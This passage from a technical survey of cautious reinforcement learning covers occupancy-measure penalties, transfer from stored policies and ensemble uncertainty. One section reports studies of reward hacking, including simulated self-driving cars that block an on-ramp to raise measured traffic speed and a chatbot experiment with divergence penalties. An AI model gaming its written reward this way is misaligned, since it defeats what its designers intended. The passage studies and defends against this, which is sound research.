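If there are several danger zones, $\rho$ can be the share of time the agent spends in the zone it visits most. Zhang and colleagues call this *peak risk*. It is convex because it is the maximum of several linear functions. Suppose a robot spends 20% of its time beside a stairwell on one route and 20% in a loading bay on another. Either route has a peak risk of 20%, but a robot that tosses a coin to choose between them averages 10% in each zone, so its penalty halves. This is a real improvement if the concern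 is wear on the floor, but not if the robot might fall down the stairs, because each run is as dangerous as before.

Another caution function is the variance of the reward *per step*:

$$\rho = \sum_{s,a} d(s,a)\,R(s,a) - \Big(\sum_{s,a} d(s,a)\,r(s,a)\Big)^2$$

Here $R$ is the average squared reward. The per-step variance differs from the variance of the return between runs. A robot that alternates between rewards of 0 and 1 on a fixed schedule has a per-step variance of about 0.25, even though every run earns the same return.

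Per-step variance is not convex. A policy that earns 1 at every step has zero variance, as does one that earns 0 at every step, but an even mixture of the two has a variance of 0.25. Mixing policies never brings the penalty below the average of their separate penalties, so some deterministic policy is always optimal. It is hard to find because the objective can have many local peaks. Zhang and colleagues introduce a second distribution, use a quadratic penalty to keep it close to the first, and improve each in turn. They prove only that this method approaches a point where small changes no longer help, and that point might not be the best solution.

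The designers can also penalise divergence from demonstrated behaviour. If $\bar d$ is the occupancy measure of a careful driver, the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence* is

$$\rho = \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim d}\left[\,\log d(s,a) - \log \bar d(s,a)\,\right]$$

The average weights each state-action pair by the share of time the robot spends there. The penalty is zero when the robot spends its time exactly as the driver does. If the recordings show where the driver went but not which controls the driver used, the formula can still compare how much time each spends in each state. Nobody has to list the dangers, but the penalty also applies to harmless departures, including improvements on the driver's habits.

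### Learning the allocation from samples

Solving the program directly requires the transition probabilities, which the agent usually does not know. Zhang and colleagues therefore attach a Lagrange multiplier to each state's balance equation. The multiplier works as a price on any mismatch between visits and arrivals. Their algorithm begins with equal time everywhere and repeats four steps:

1. Draw a state-action pair, usually in proportion to the current $\lambda$ and occasionally at random.
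2. Get a next state and a reward for that pair from a simulator.
3. Adjust the prices so that the current mismatch costs more.
4. Change $\lambda$ to favour pairs with a high reward and a valuable next state, after subtracting $c$ times the slope of the penalty. Then rescale it to the correct total.

The average of $\lambda$ over all rounds gives the policy. For convex penalties, the number of samples needed grows almost in proportion to the number of state-action pairs, as it does without caution. The bound on the number of samples also contains the factor $(1+2c\sigma)^2$, where $\sigma$ is the steepest slope of the penalty. If $c\sigma = 1$, the bound is nine times its risk-neutral value. The slope of a log barrier is unbounded, so the theorem does not cover it unless the slope is capped near the limit.

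In the experiments, an agent moved around a 10-by-10 grid. When penalized for per-step variance, it took a path that avoided the cells with the most negative rewards. Over 100 simulated runs, its average return was close to the risk-neutral agent's, and the variance was lower.

The experiment with the divergence penalty was closer to transfer. Zhang and colleagues first trained a risk-neutral policy on a grid where the agent lost 5 points for each step in one region. They then changed that region's reward to zero and also changed how reliably the agent moved. An agent penalized for diverging from the old policy learned faster and still avoided the region, while a risk-neutral agent passed through it. They compare this to a mouse that refuses food from a dish that once gave it electric shocks. Avoiding the region did no harm in this grid because the cells outside it gave more reward anyway.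 It would have reduced the agent's reward if the best new route had crossed the region.

The algorithm requires a simulator that can start from any state-action pair, and a table with an entry for every pair. Lin and colleagues remove both requirements for environments whose dynamics are linear in a known set of features. Their agent learns from ordinary runs and adds a bonus for transitions it has rarely seen. Their most efficient versions need about four times as many runs to halve the error, the same rate as ordinary reinforcement learning of this type.

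These guarantees work best when the penalty at one state-action pair depends on the time spent in only a few others. A separate limit on each cell meets this condition, but a limit on the total time in a large danger zone does not, because the penalty in each cell then depends on the time spent in all the others. Lin and colleagues leave neural networks and other nonlinear methods to future work.

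### Similar actions in different places

A divergence penalty can compare either the actions two policies choose in each state or how much time they spend in each state, and the results can be very different. Suppose a careful policy presses the wrong button in 0.1% of steps, and the button traps the robot for the rest of the run. At $\gamma = 0.99$, the robot spends about 9% of its discounted time trapped. A second policy that presses the button in 1% of steps chooses almost the same actions, but the robot then spends about half its discounted time trapped.

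In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) tested both kinds of penalty as a defence against *reward hacking*, in which a policy scores highly on the reward its designers wrote but does badly at what they wanted. In one simulation, the written reward was the average speed of traffic. Self-driving cars raised it by blocking a highway on-ramp, which kept the highway clear but left the cars on the ramp waiting indefinitely. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, the written reward included the cost of insulin. A policy that usually gave only slightly less insulin than the reference policy let the patient's glucose move far outside the healthy range.

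Laidlaw and colleagues favour the $\chi^2$ divergence over KL divergence because it penalises unusual states more heavily. Suppose the reference policy spends 2% of its time in dangerous states and the new policy spends 20%. If states are classed only as dangerous or safe, the KL divergence is 0.30 and the $\chi^2$ divergence is 1.65. If the reference policy spends only 0.2% of its time in dangerous states, they rise to 0.74 and 19.6.

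Penalizing the $\chi^2$ divergence between occupancy measures gives a provable lower bound on the improvement in true reward. The bound depends on how well the written and true rewards correlate under the reference policy. A second proof shows that almost no penalty on actions alone can give such a guarantee in general.

Occupancy divergence is harder to compute. Laidlaw and colleagues train a second network to classify state-action pairs as coming from the new policy or the reference, and they convert its output into a penalty on the reward. The table gives the median true reward over five training runs with $\chi^2$ penalties on actions and on state-action occupancy. Higher is better, and the traffic and glucose figures are in thousands.

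| Environment | Reference policy | No penalty | Action penalty | Occupancy penalty | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.29 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.29 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Glucose | −72.6 | −599.0 | −74.8 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Tomato-watering grid | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.24 | 9.17 | 8.54 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 | same as action | not run |

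Occupancy penalties outperformed action penalties in the first four environments. The advantage was small for traffic and large for glucose, where penalising actions did not improve on the reference policy. In the pandemic simulation, both methods remained far below a policy trained on the true reward. Performance also depends on what the occupancy measure includes. When it recorded states without actions, the $\chi^2$ penalty scored −2.18 in traffic, worse than the action penalty and barely better than the reference policy.

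Each figure uses the caution weight that gave the highest true reward. Designers who do not know the true reward cannot choose the weight this way, but occupancy penalties also did well over a wider range of weights.

For the chatbot, the two penalties are mathematically the same. The model writes one reply to each prompt and stops, so its reply does not affect which prompt comes next, and two models given the same prompts can differ only in their replies. The penalties are no longer equivalent when a model holds a longer conversation or uses tools, because its earlier actions then affect what it encounters later. The chatbot experiment compared divergences, and $\chi^2$ did slightly better than the usual KL penalty (16.94 against 16.81).

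### When no weight works

A penalty on distance from a safe policy has to permit useful changes while blocking harmful ones. Suppose the safe policy earns a reward of 5, a real improvement earns 8 at a divergence of 1, and a hack earns 20 at a divergence of 2. If the penalty is $c$ times the divergence, the agent prefers the improvement to the safe policy only if $c$ is below 3, and to the hack only if $c$ is above 12, so no value of $c$ makes it choose the improvement.

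Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, looked for this problem in four gridworlds. In each one they trained a safe policy, a hacking policy and a policy with access to the true reward, and calculated whether any weight would rank the third highest. In a task with rocks and diamonds, no weight worked in any of ten training runs. In a box-moving task, a suitable weight existed in 0% to 60% of runs, depending on the divergence and on how they added randomness to the policies. The figures were 0% to 30% for tomato watering and 40% to 100% for a task with an absent supervisor.

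The tomato result and the success in the table come from different tests, so they don't necessarily conflict. Laidlaw and colleagues trained a policy on the penalised objective and checked whether it beat the reference, whereas Opryshko and colleagues ranked three finished policies to see whether the best one came first. A fourth policy, somewhat better than the safe one and free of hacking, might have scored highest in some of their failed cases. Their results still show that an occupancy penalty can rule out the best behaviour along with the worst. They propose screening the agent's training experiences instead, which requires an initial set of experiences without hacking.

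In *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) train the agent against an adversarially chosen reward function. They report that this gives better worst-case performance and more stable results than Laidlaw and colleagues' method.

### Safe on average, dangerous in a single run

An occupancy measure is an average over runs, so a limit on it can hold even when many single runs break it. In the two-route example, with a barrier at $\delta = 0.10$ and $c = 0.5$, the short route alone is over the limit, but the best mixture still uses it in 28% of runs. The average danger share is then 7%, which is within the limit, but in those 28% of runs the robot spends 20% of its time in danger, twice the limit.

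Applying the barrier to each run separately would rule out the short route entirely. *Solving General-Utility Markov Decision Processes in the Single-Trial Regime with Online Planning* (2025) notes that with a linear penalty, averaging over runs before or after calculating the penalty gives the same result. With a curved penalty, the order can change which policy is best. This order also matters for the guarantees from Lin and colleagues, which apply to a mixture that randomly picks one of the training policies for each run. The mixture can be close to optimal on average even if some of its policies perform poorly.

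In *Risk-Aware General-Utility Markov Decision Processes*, Santos, Vital and colleagues (2026) calculate the objective for each run and then apply an entropic risk measure to the results, so that bad runs count more. In their opening example, a robot tries to explore three rooms evenly, but entering the third may damage it beyond repair. A cautious robot keeps moving between the two safe rooms and gets the same middling score every time. A bolder one sometimes explores all three rooms and sometimes breaks down.

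To control single runs, the agent has to remember where it has been. Santos and colleagues extend the state with a running tally of visits and choose actions by simulating many possible continuations. The number of possible tallies grows extremely fast with the length of the run, so the agent plans from its current position instead of working out a complete policy in advance.

The test used a 10-by-10 grid where the agent had to visit all the squares as evenly as possible but could get stuck on difficult terrain. With almost no risk aversion, the average cost over 128 runs was 0.167 and the worst was 0.93. With strong risk aversion, the average rose to 0.30 and the worst fell to 0.48. The cautious agent avoided the worst outcomes by staying in a corner away from the difficult squares, so it explored less.

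In another test on the same grid, the agent had to imitate a given pattern of visits. The most cautious agent almost completely avoided difficult terrain for the first 40 steps, then entered it. Santos and colleagues attribute this to discounting, which gives less weight to getting stuck late in a run. Any limit on discounted time has the same weakness. At $\gamma = 0.9$, a step in danger after 40 earlier steps counts only 1.5% as much as one at the start, but a fall down the stairs does the same damage at either time.

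### A penalty on each action

A much simpler method is to give every state-action pair its own penalty and subtract it when choosing an action. *Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (Shahrooei and Baheri, 2025) scores each action by $Q(s,a) - \beta U(s,a)$, where $\beta$ is the caution weight and $U$ is a risk indicator. This method doesn't require marking dangerous states or estimating an occupancy measure.

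To calculate $U$, the agent turns its current action values in a state into a probability distribution over actions, and does the same with the updated values it is learning towards. It then uses *optimal transport* to find the way to turn one distribution into the other with the smallest total transport distance. An action's penalty is the net amount of probability that moves to or from it, divided by that total distance.

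In the paper's example, the action with the highest value has $Q = 0.4$ and $U = 0.62$, and another has $Q = 0.3$ and $U = 0.37$. At $\beta = 0.5$ their scores are about 0.09 and 0.11, so the agent takes the second action despite its lower value. It still does not choose the action with the smallest risk indicator, which has only $Q = 0.2$.

Shahrooei and Baheri tested the method on a small grid with a cliff and a region that forced the agent towards it. The method averaged 21.7 failures, compared with 72.7 for SARSA, a standard learning algorithm, and its average return was 88, compared with 72. The benefit was much smaller for a simulated rover that could not see obstacles directly. Collisions fell by about 5% in the easiest version and did not change on the largest map.

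The indicator measures how much the agent's estimates are still shifting, which is only indirectly related to danger. If nothing in the environment is random, the estimates eventually settle and the mismatch disappears, even at the edge of a cliff. Shahrooei and Baheri prove that a large enough $\beta$ reduces time in risky states, but their proof assumes that the actions leading to those states have high indicators.

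The penalty is also local, because the agent subtracts $U$ when it compares actions but leaves it out of the rewards from which it learns $Q$. The score for entering a corridor therefore omits the penalties on actions further along, and the agent may enter before those penalties affect its choice. An occupancy penalty counts the whole corridor from the start, if the agent can predict how much time it will spend there.

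## Adding caution when old policies are reused for a new task

An occupancy penalty is easiest to calculate for a policy that already exists. A robot with a library of old policies can work out in advance how much time it would spend in each state under each policy. If a new task has the same dynamics, those figures still hold, and only the reward and the list of dangers are new. Chehade and colleagues based their method, Caution-Aware Transfer, on this fact. It chooses among policies the agent has already learned, using the kind of penalty that Zhang and colleagues designed.

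The library also limits what the penalty can do, because the agent can only recombine the behaviour it has stored. It may miss a new safe route through the building that an agent optimising its occupancy measure directly could find.

### Scoring the library

The agent first learns a risk-neutral policy for each source task and keeps its successor features. When the target task arrives, it uses them to calculate every stored policy's action values under the new reward. It also calculates one penalty per policy, $\rho(d^{\pi_j})$, from the policy's occupancy measure and whatever danger zone or other caution function the operators have specified. Then, in each state, it takes the action with the highest penalised score under any policy:

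$$\pi(s) \in \arg\max_a \max_j \left[\,Q^{\pi_j}(s,a) - c\,\rho(d^{\pi_j})\right]$$

With $c = 0$, this is generalised policy improvement. The method requires no training on the new task. If the operators move the danger zone, the agent recalculates the penalties and keeps the same policies.

The agent can solve for the occupancy measures exactly in a small grid, but in a continuous environment it has to estimate them by running each policy and recording where it goes. When Chehade and colleagues did this for one policy in a simulated navigation task, each 1,000-step run took about 0.94 seconds. An estimate from 50 runs placed only about 1.3% of the discounted time differently from one based on 200 runs.

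Suppose the library holds two policies and the robot is at a junction. Under policy A, going left is worth 10 and going right 8, and A's penalty is 3. Under policy B, going left is worth 7 and going right 7.5, and B's penalty is 1.5.

| Caution weight | A, left | A, right | B, left | B, right | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 8 | 7 | 7.5 | left |
| 1 | 7 | 5 | 5.5 | 6 | left |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 4.5 | right |
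| 5 | −5 | −7 | −0.5 | 0 | right |

The choice changes when $10 - 3c = 7.5 - 1.5c$, at a weight of about 1.67.

### One penalty for the whole policy

Both actions get the same penalty under policy A, so left beats right by 2 points under A at every caution weight $c$. Changing the weight can change which policy gives the highest score, but not how a single policy ranks the actions. A robot with only one stored policy therefore behaves the same at $c = 0$ and $c = 1{,}000{,}000$.

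When $c$ is very large, the penalty outweighs the differences in return, so the highest score in every state comes from the policy with the smallest penalty, here B. Even though the robot then uses only B's values, its exposure to danger can differ from B's. B's value for going right is the return from going right once and then following B, but the robot repeats the comparison at every step and may keep taking actions that B would not have taken.

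Another problem is that the action value describes what happens from the robot's current position onwards, while the penalty describes whole runs from the usual starting point. Suppose all of A's danger lies in a corridor near the start, and the robot has just left it. The rest of A's route is harmless, but A still carries its penalty of 3, so the robot may switch to B and take a longer route without being any safer.

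The reverse error is worse. B may have a low penalty because its runs normally start across the building from a stairwell. If A has brought the robot to the top of the stairs, B's route to the goal from there may follow the edge, and B's penalty does not account for that risk.

An agent could recalculate the penalty from its current position. A version of the method for language models does something somewhat similar. Its two stored policies are 7-billion-parameter models, and an action is the next token (a word or piece of a word). The penalty is the KL divergence between a model's next-token probabilities and those of a safe reference model, so it changes as the text grows. Chehade and colleagues found that selection without the penalty scored highest on the target reward model, but GPT-4, acting as judge, preferred the penalised responses in most comparisons. However, this penalty applies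 to actions and measures only how unusual the next token is, without accounting for the text that will follow.

### Two safe policies and a dangerous combination

Nothing in the rule measures the exposure of the combined policy, and it can be higher than that of any policy in the library.

Suppose a delivery trip has two legs, and each leg has a quick way past a hazard and a slow way around it. Policy A takes the quick way on the first leg and the slow way on the second. Policy B does the opposite. Each spends 10% of its discounted time in danger, so their penalties are equal and cancel whenever the two are compared. If A has a slightly higher forecast at the start, the robot takes A's quick way on the first leg. At the halfway point B has the higher forecast, so the robot takes B's quick way on the second. It now spends about 20% of its time in danger, whatever the value of $c$.

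Switching policies halfway also lets generalised policy improvement earn more than any of its source policies. Here, taking both quick ways adds both the extra return and the extra danger. If the operators had set a limit of 15%, each stored policy would have met it.

In *TRAM*, Chehade and colleagues say openly that the rule does not optimise the combined policy's own penalty, and they give a formula for the difference. For a convex caution function,

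$$\rho(d) \le \sum_j \omega_j\,\rho(d^{\pi_j}) + L\,\Big\| d - \sum_j \omega_j d^{\pi_j}\Big\|_1$$

Here $d$ is the occupancy measure of the combined policy, and the $\omega_j$ are any non-negative weights that add up to 1. The double bars denote the sum of absolute differences over all state-action pairs. The Lipschitz constant $L$ limits how much the penalty can change per unit of that difference. If the combined policy's occupancy measure equals a weighted average of the old ones, the last term is zero with those weights, and the combined policy's penalty is at most the same weighted average of the old penalties. In the two-leg example, every weighted average puts 10% of the time in danger and the combined policy spends 20% there, so the difference is at least 0.2. When the penalty is the share of time spent in danger, $L$ is one half, so the last term is at least 0.1, which covers the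 extra 10 percentage points.

The formula is correct, but someone can calculate its last term only after running the combined policy and recording where it goes. They could instead count the time it spends in danger directly from that record. Running the policy is easy and well worth doing in a simulator, but a real robot would have to make the run before the penalty could screen it.

### A bound on what the agent can lose

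Despite this gap, Chehade and colleagues prove a limit on how far the combined policy can fall short of the best cautious policy for the new task, where both are scored by return minus $c\rho$:

$$\text{shortfall} \le \min_j \left[\frac{2}{1-\gamma}\,\|r - r_j\|_\infty + (4L + K)\,c\right]$$

The double bars with the infinity sign denote the largest difference in reward between the target task and source task $j$ over all state-action pairs. $K$ is the penalty's maximum size.

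The first term comes from the change in reward. If two reward functions never differ by more than 0.1 per step, any fixed policy's return differs by at most $0.1/(1-\gamma)$ between the tasks. The proof makes two comparisons of this kind, one between the best risk-neutral policies of the two tasks and one between the old policy's returns in the two tasks, which gives the factor of 2.

The proof then moves from risk-neutral policies to cautious ones. The best cautious policy gets less reward than the best risk-neutral policy only if its penalty is lower by at least as much. Two occupancy measures can differ by at most 2 in total, so the penalty can be lower by at most $2Lc$. The old policy's penalty may also exceed that of the best cautious policy by up to another $2Lc$.

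The last step of the proof uses the argument from ordinary generalised policy improvement that choosing again can only help, and concludes that the combined policy's *return* is at least as high as the best penalised score in the library. To bound the combined policy's penalised score, the proof then subtracts that policy's penalty. This penalty has not been measured, so the proof uses its largest possible value, which adds a $Kc$ term to the bound.

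With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward difference of 0.1, $L = K = 1$ and $c = 5$, the reward term is 2 and the caution terms are 25, for a total bound of 27. If rewards and the penalty both lie between 0 and 1, returns cannot exceed 10 and penalised scores lie between −5 and 10. The worst policy therefore scores at most 15 points below the best, so a bound of 27 does not rule it out.

Most of the total does not depend on how similar the tasks are. If the target task had the same reward as a source task, the bound would still be 25, while Barreto and colleagues' bound would fall to zero if the values were accurate. With these constants, the cautious bound excludes some policies only when $2 + 5c$ is less than $10 + c$, which means the weight $c$ is below 2. Using the tighter value $L = 1/2$ for a danger share lowers the bound, but only to 17 at $c = 5$.

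The revised analysis in *TRAM* improves the reward term by counting differences only along the paths that the relevant policies take. If the reward in one cell changes by 1, and a policy reaches that cell once after ten steps, the change adds about 0.35 at $\gamma = 0.9$, whereas the largest-difference version adds 10. A reward change in a room that none of these policies enters adds nothing. The revision also reduces the caution terms to $4Lc$. With the same constants, they come to 20, still more than the largest possible gap.

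The optimisation problem that defines the best cautious policy subtracts $c\rho$ from the average reward per discounted step, while the transfer rule subtracts it from action values. These quantities again differ in scale by a factor of $1-\gamma$, so anyone comparing the two policies has to rescale $c$ first.

### Where the conditions fail

The theorem requires a penalty with bounded size and slope. The log barrier, $-\log(\delta - x)$, where $x$ is the danger share and $\delta$ is its limit, has neither. *TRAM* lists a smooth barrier among the functions that meet the slope condition, but the log barrier meets it only if something keeps $x$ away from $\delta$.

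If every relevant policy stays at least 0.1 below a limit of $\delta = 0.5$, then $K = -\log 0.1 \approx 2.3$ and $L = 5$. The caution terms become $22.3c$, and the bound at $c = 5$ rises from 27 to about 114. The combined policy must also meet the condition, and the two-leg trip shows why checking the stored policies can't establish that it does.

The original proof also assumes that a policy's caution penalty is almost the same in successive states. The argument about choosing again requires the scores available at the next state to support the score the agent has just acted on. They could fail to do so if the penalty depends on the robot's position, since it may jump as the robot gets closer to danger.

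This holds automatically when each policy has one stored number, because the number never changes during a run. The drawback, as described above, is that the number doesn't depend on the robot's position, so A is still penalized after the robot has passed the corridor.

Whether the proof needs an extra assumption for a position-dependent penalty depends on the penalty's formula. It needs none for the danger share, because the share of future time in danger, seen from the current state, is always at least $\gamma$ times the expected share seen from the next one. The log barrier does require the assumption, and it can change sharply between states. With $\delta = 0.5$ and $\gamma = 0.9$, suppose the share is 0.49 seen from the next state, and therefore 0.441 seen from the current, safe state. The penalty then rises from 2.83 to 4.61 in one step, and at $c = 5$ the score drops by nearly 9 points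 in a task where the highest possible return is 10. The assumption is therefore least plausible near the limit, which is where the barrier is meant to take effect.

### Results in gridworlds

The guarantee is weak, so the evidence for the method is mainly experimental. Chehade and colleagues first tested it on ten gridworld tasks with rewards of +0.3, −0.8 and +10, using a log barrier with $\delta = 0.5$. Caution-Aware Transfer avoided the danger zones, unlike the baseline, Gimelfarb and colleagues' variance-based transfer.

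The rewards make this a reasonable test of caution. A reward of 10 outweighs a dozen steps at −0.8, so an agent that maximizes only return will accept many negative rewards to reach it. The barrier penalizes moderate danger only lightly. A policy that avoids danger completely has a penalty of 0.69, and one that spends 30% of its discounted time in danger has a penalty of 1.61. With $c = 1$, the agent would give up less than one point of return to reduce that share from 30% to zero. Only policies that spend close to half their discounted time in danger receive a heavy penalty.

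*TRAM* also reports gridworld tests that used the variance of the reward per step as the penalty. The occupancy-based rule detected paths with unstable rewards that the variance of the whole return did not reveal. Once the risk was removed, the agent using the occupancy-based rule took the high-reward path, while the agent using return variance stayed cautious.

A small grid is the method's best case because the agent can calculate action values and occupancy measures exactly, which leaves no estimation error in the scores.

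### Switching during a run

A harder test in *TRAM* shows how much the agent gains by choosing a policy again at every step. A simulated robot had to reach a goal that none of its 39 stored policies had trained on, with a circular barrier near the direct path. The penalty was $-\log(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability that a run of the stored policy enters the circle. This replaces average time in danger with the chance of an accident in a single run, which is closer to what most operators would want to know.

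Chehade and colleagues compared an agent that picks one policy for the whole run with an agent that applies the rule in every state.

| How the agent chooses | Caution weight | Reached the goal | Entered the barrier |
|---|---|---|---|
| One policy per run | 0 | 100% | 91% |
| One policy per run | 1 | 63% | 50% |
| One policy per run | 1.5 | 46% | 29% |
| One policy per run | 2 | 13% | 3% |
| Again in every state | 10,000 | 88% | 41% |
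| Again in every state | 12,000 | 81% | 29% |
| Again in every state | 16,000 | 72% | 22% |

Where both agents entered the barrier in 29% of runs, the agent that could switch policies reached the goal in 81% of runs and the other in 46%. The gain in success was much larger than any extra danger the switching caused here. The switching agent didn't need much of the library. In the runs with low weights, it took about 81% of its steps from one policy, 14% from a second and 5% from a third.

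The weights in the two halves of the table differ so much because the scores are on different scales. The agent that chose once compared average returns, which were at most about 2.3. The agent that switched compared the networks' action values, which ranged from about 100 to 100,000. Those values are so far from the measured returns that the switching agent's weight can't be read as points of return per unit of risk.

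In a test with a larger barrier and a plain probability as the penalty, the experimenters raised the penalty weight to one million. The robot then entered the barrier in 8.6% of runs and reached the goal in 10.2%. At that weight the agent mostly uses the least exposed policies, which in this library evidently seldom went near the goal.

Training a new policy worked better when there was time for it. A policy trained on the new task for 750,000 steps, with a Lagrange multiplier on barrier hits, reached the goal in 99.7% of runs and hit the barrier in 24%, above its target of 10%. The transferred policy with a moderate weight reached the goal in only 63% of runs and hit the barrier in 36%. Training the new policy took roughly 40 minutes in a simulator. The library is useful for a robot that can't do this training because it has to respond to a new hazard quickly or has no simulator of the new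 building.

### Should the old policies be cautious too?

Chehade and colleagues train their source policies without any caution and add it only when scoring them on the new task, whereas Gimelfarb and colleagues train theirs to be risk-averse from the start. The two groups disagree about what the library of source policies should contain, but they agree that the agent needs caution when it scores those policies on the new task. Gimelfarb and colleagues conjecture that the way an agent evaluates its sources matters most.

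In one example used to argue for risk-neutral sources, transfer from cautiously trained policies failed in about 80% of runs, compared with about 15% for risk-neutral transfer. Caution learned in one task can therefore do harm in another. A robot that learned to avoid the east corridor because of a hazard there will have only western routes in its library. If the hazard in the new task is in the west, adding a penalty during transfer can't supply the missing eastern route. However, one example does not show how often this happens.

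The premises of the general argument are not equally strong. One premise is that operators often learn about a hazard only after training. This is true of many robots, and in those cases cautious training guards against the wrong hazard. But some hazards are present in every environment the robot enters. Stairs are dangerous in every building, so a library of policies loses little if all of them learned to avoid stairs.

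Another premise is that the rule can only use behaviour that some stored policy provides. This follows from the formula and makes a varied set of stored policies valuable.

The variety of policies in the library depends at least as much on the source tasks as on the attitude to risk during training. *TRAM* assumes that risk-neutral training gives the most variety, arguing that it maximises coverage of the polytope of possible occupancy measures. This can't be right in general. If the robot with the short, dangerous route and the long, safe one trains without caution on ten goals that all lie beyond the same fork, it may learn ten policies that take the short route, and then no caution weight will make it take the long one. Cautious training on the same goals would produce an equally narrow library of ten policies that take the long route.

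The theorems also don't settle whether source policies should be trained cautiously. Of the two theorems by Gimelfarb and colleagues, only the one on near-optimality requires risk-averse source policies, so the one on improvement gives no reason to train them cautiously. The theorem for Caution-Aware Transfer, as Chehade and colleagues state it, allows source policies that are risk-averse or not.

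There is in fact a stronger theoretical argument for cautious sources than either paper makes. Suppose the caution function and its weight are the same in the old task and the new one. Let $J$ be a policy's expected return in the new task and $J_{\text{old}}$ its return in the old one, with rewards that differ by at most 0.1 and $\gamma = 0.9$, so that the two returns differ by at most 1. If $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the best cautious policy for the old task and $\pi^*$ the best for the new one, then

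$$
\begin{aligned}
J(\pi^*) - c\,\rho(d^{\pi^*}) &\le J_{\text{old}}(\pi^*) + 1 - c\,\rho(d^{\pi^*}) \\
&\le J_{\text{old}}(\pi_{\text{old}}) + 1 - c\,\rho(d^{\pi_{\text{old}}}) \\
&\le J(\pi_{\text{old}}) + 2 - c\,\rho(d^{\pi_{\text{old}}})
\end{aligned}
$$

A robot that keeps following the old cautious policy therefore loses at most 2 points, whatever the weight. If it switches between policies, its unmeasured exposure can add up to $Kc$ to that loss, which raises the bound to 7 in the earlier example. The bound for risk-neutral sources was 27, which is 20 higher because the proof adds $4Lc$ to get from risk-neutral policies to cautious ones.

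The middle line of the calculation requires the old policy to have been the best one under the *same* penalty. If the danger zone is new, that line no longer holds and the advantage is lost. The disagreement therefore depends mostly on whether the hazards of the new task were known during training. Cautious source policies have a much better guarantee if the hazards were known, but otherwise they may avoid the wrong corridor.

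Chehade and colleagues attribute the baseline's needless caution in the gridworld to its risk-averse training. This is plausible, but the two agents also differed in their penalties, so the comparison doesn't establish the cause. A cleaner experiment would score both kinds of library with the same rule and weight.

For now, a library that mixes cautious and risk-neutral policies seems sensible. If the values are accurate, adding a cautious policy to a set of risk-neutral ones cannot lower the highest score available in any state, and it may supply the long route that the others lack. However, it requires extra training and adds one more forecast that could be wrong. Training some source policies against invented danger zones in different places might help for the same reason, even if none of them matches the real zone.

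### If the dynamics change as well

*TRAM* also includes a theorem for the case where the agent calculates its action values with a slightly wrong model of the dynamics. If the model misplaces at most a fraction $\delta_p$ of the probability at each step, and no action value exceeds $B$, the bound grows by

$$\frac{4\gamma^2 B\,\delta_p}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

With $\gamma = 0.9$, $B = 10$ and an error of 1%, the formula gives 32.4, more than three times the highest possible return. Real losses may be far smaller, since the formula allows for errors in the worst direction at every step. The calculation also assumes that the penalties are right, which is doubtful if the robot recorded its occupancy measures under the old dynamics.

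## Penalties for unfamiliar dynamics

On a wet floor, the robot's stored successor features and occupancy measures are out of date. To act cautiously, it needs to estimate how wrong its predictions might be.

### Ignorance and chance

A robot may be unable to predict its braking distance because the floor is patchy or because it has never braked on this surface. Ten practice stops would reduce the uncertainty that comes from inexperience, called epistemic uncertainty, but not the random variation caused by the patchy floor.

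Disagreement within an ensemble can serve as an estimate of epistemic uncertainty. *Planning to Explore via Self-Supervised World Models* (2020) explains why. The networks start from different random settings and receive the data in different orders, so they differ on inputs that the data did not contain, and they converge once someone adds those inputs to the training set. If network $i$ predicts a mean $\mu_i$ and a variance $\sigma_i^2$, the total variance of the ensemble's prediction splits in two:

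$$\underbrace{\frac{1}{N}\sum_i \sigma_i^2}_{\text{chance}} \;+\; \underbrace{\frac{1}{N}\sum_i (\mu_i - \bar\mu)^2}_{\text{disagreement}}$$

Suppose five networks all predict a braking distance of 2 metres on a dry floor, each with a variance of 0.25. On an unfamiliar floor they predict 1, 2, 2, 3 and 4 metres with the same variance. The chance term, which is the average of the predicted variances, is 0.25 on both floors. The disagreement term, which is the variance of the five predicted distances, rises from 0 to 1.04. *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) separates these two terms for real robots. The size of the disagreement term depends on the task, as noted in *UNIQ* (2026), so a caution weight tuned for one robot may be useless on another.

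### Practising in many sandboxes

CARL (Cautious Adaptation in RL) is the sandbox-trained method that Zhang and colleagues tested on longer poles and wider cars. (This is not the Zhang who introduced the occupancy penalty.) The experimenters pick a random environment for each training episode, such as a new car width, without telling the agent which one. The networks' predictions for a given series of steering commands therefore spread over the paths that cars of different widths would take. Training on a single car would not teach a model this spread. Zhang and colleagues found that the spread matched the true paths more closely as training went on.

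In the target environment, the agent uses the model to plan. It generates several hundred action sequences, simulates each one many times over the next 8 to 25 steps, refines the best, carries out the first action and plans again. The agent can score a sequence cautiously in two ways.

One approach is to average the predicted return over only the worst half of the simulated outcomes, a share that Zhang and colleagues chose heuristically. This needs no danger labels, but it does not distinguish chance from a lack of knowledge about the dynamics, since either can put an outcome in the worst half.

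The other is to subtract a penalty for predicted catastrophe:

$$\text{score}(A) = R(A) - \lambda\, g(A)$$

Here $R(A)$ is the average predicted return of the sequence $A$, and $g(A)$ is the share of networks that predict a catastrophe, summed over the steps of $A$. Suppose a risky action has a predicted return of 10, but two of the five networks predict a crash, and a safe action has a predicted return of 7. The risky action scores $10 - 0.4\lambda$, so the safe one scores higher once $\lambda$ exceeds 7.5. Zhang and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 10,000 times the number of networks. One network predicting one catastrophic step then lowers the score by 10,000, far more than the rewards in any of their tasks, so the penalty nearly rules out any sequence with such a prediction.

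A network counts towards $g$ only if it predicts a chance of catastrophe above one half. If all five networks predict 45%, the action gets no penalty, but if they all predict 55%, it gets the full penalty. Lowering the threshold to 0.25 made the driving agent much worse, even though it makes the penalty more cautious. The agent often failed to turn the corner, and sometimes hit other road edges that it had not met in training. With a threshold of 0.75, it had the most collisions as the car got wider.

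The agent keeps training its networks on what happens as it acts. Their predictions move closer together, so the penalty shrinks without any change to $\lambda$.

### Poles, cars, a cheetah and a hand

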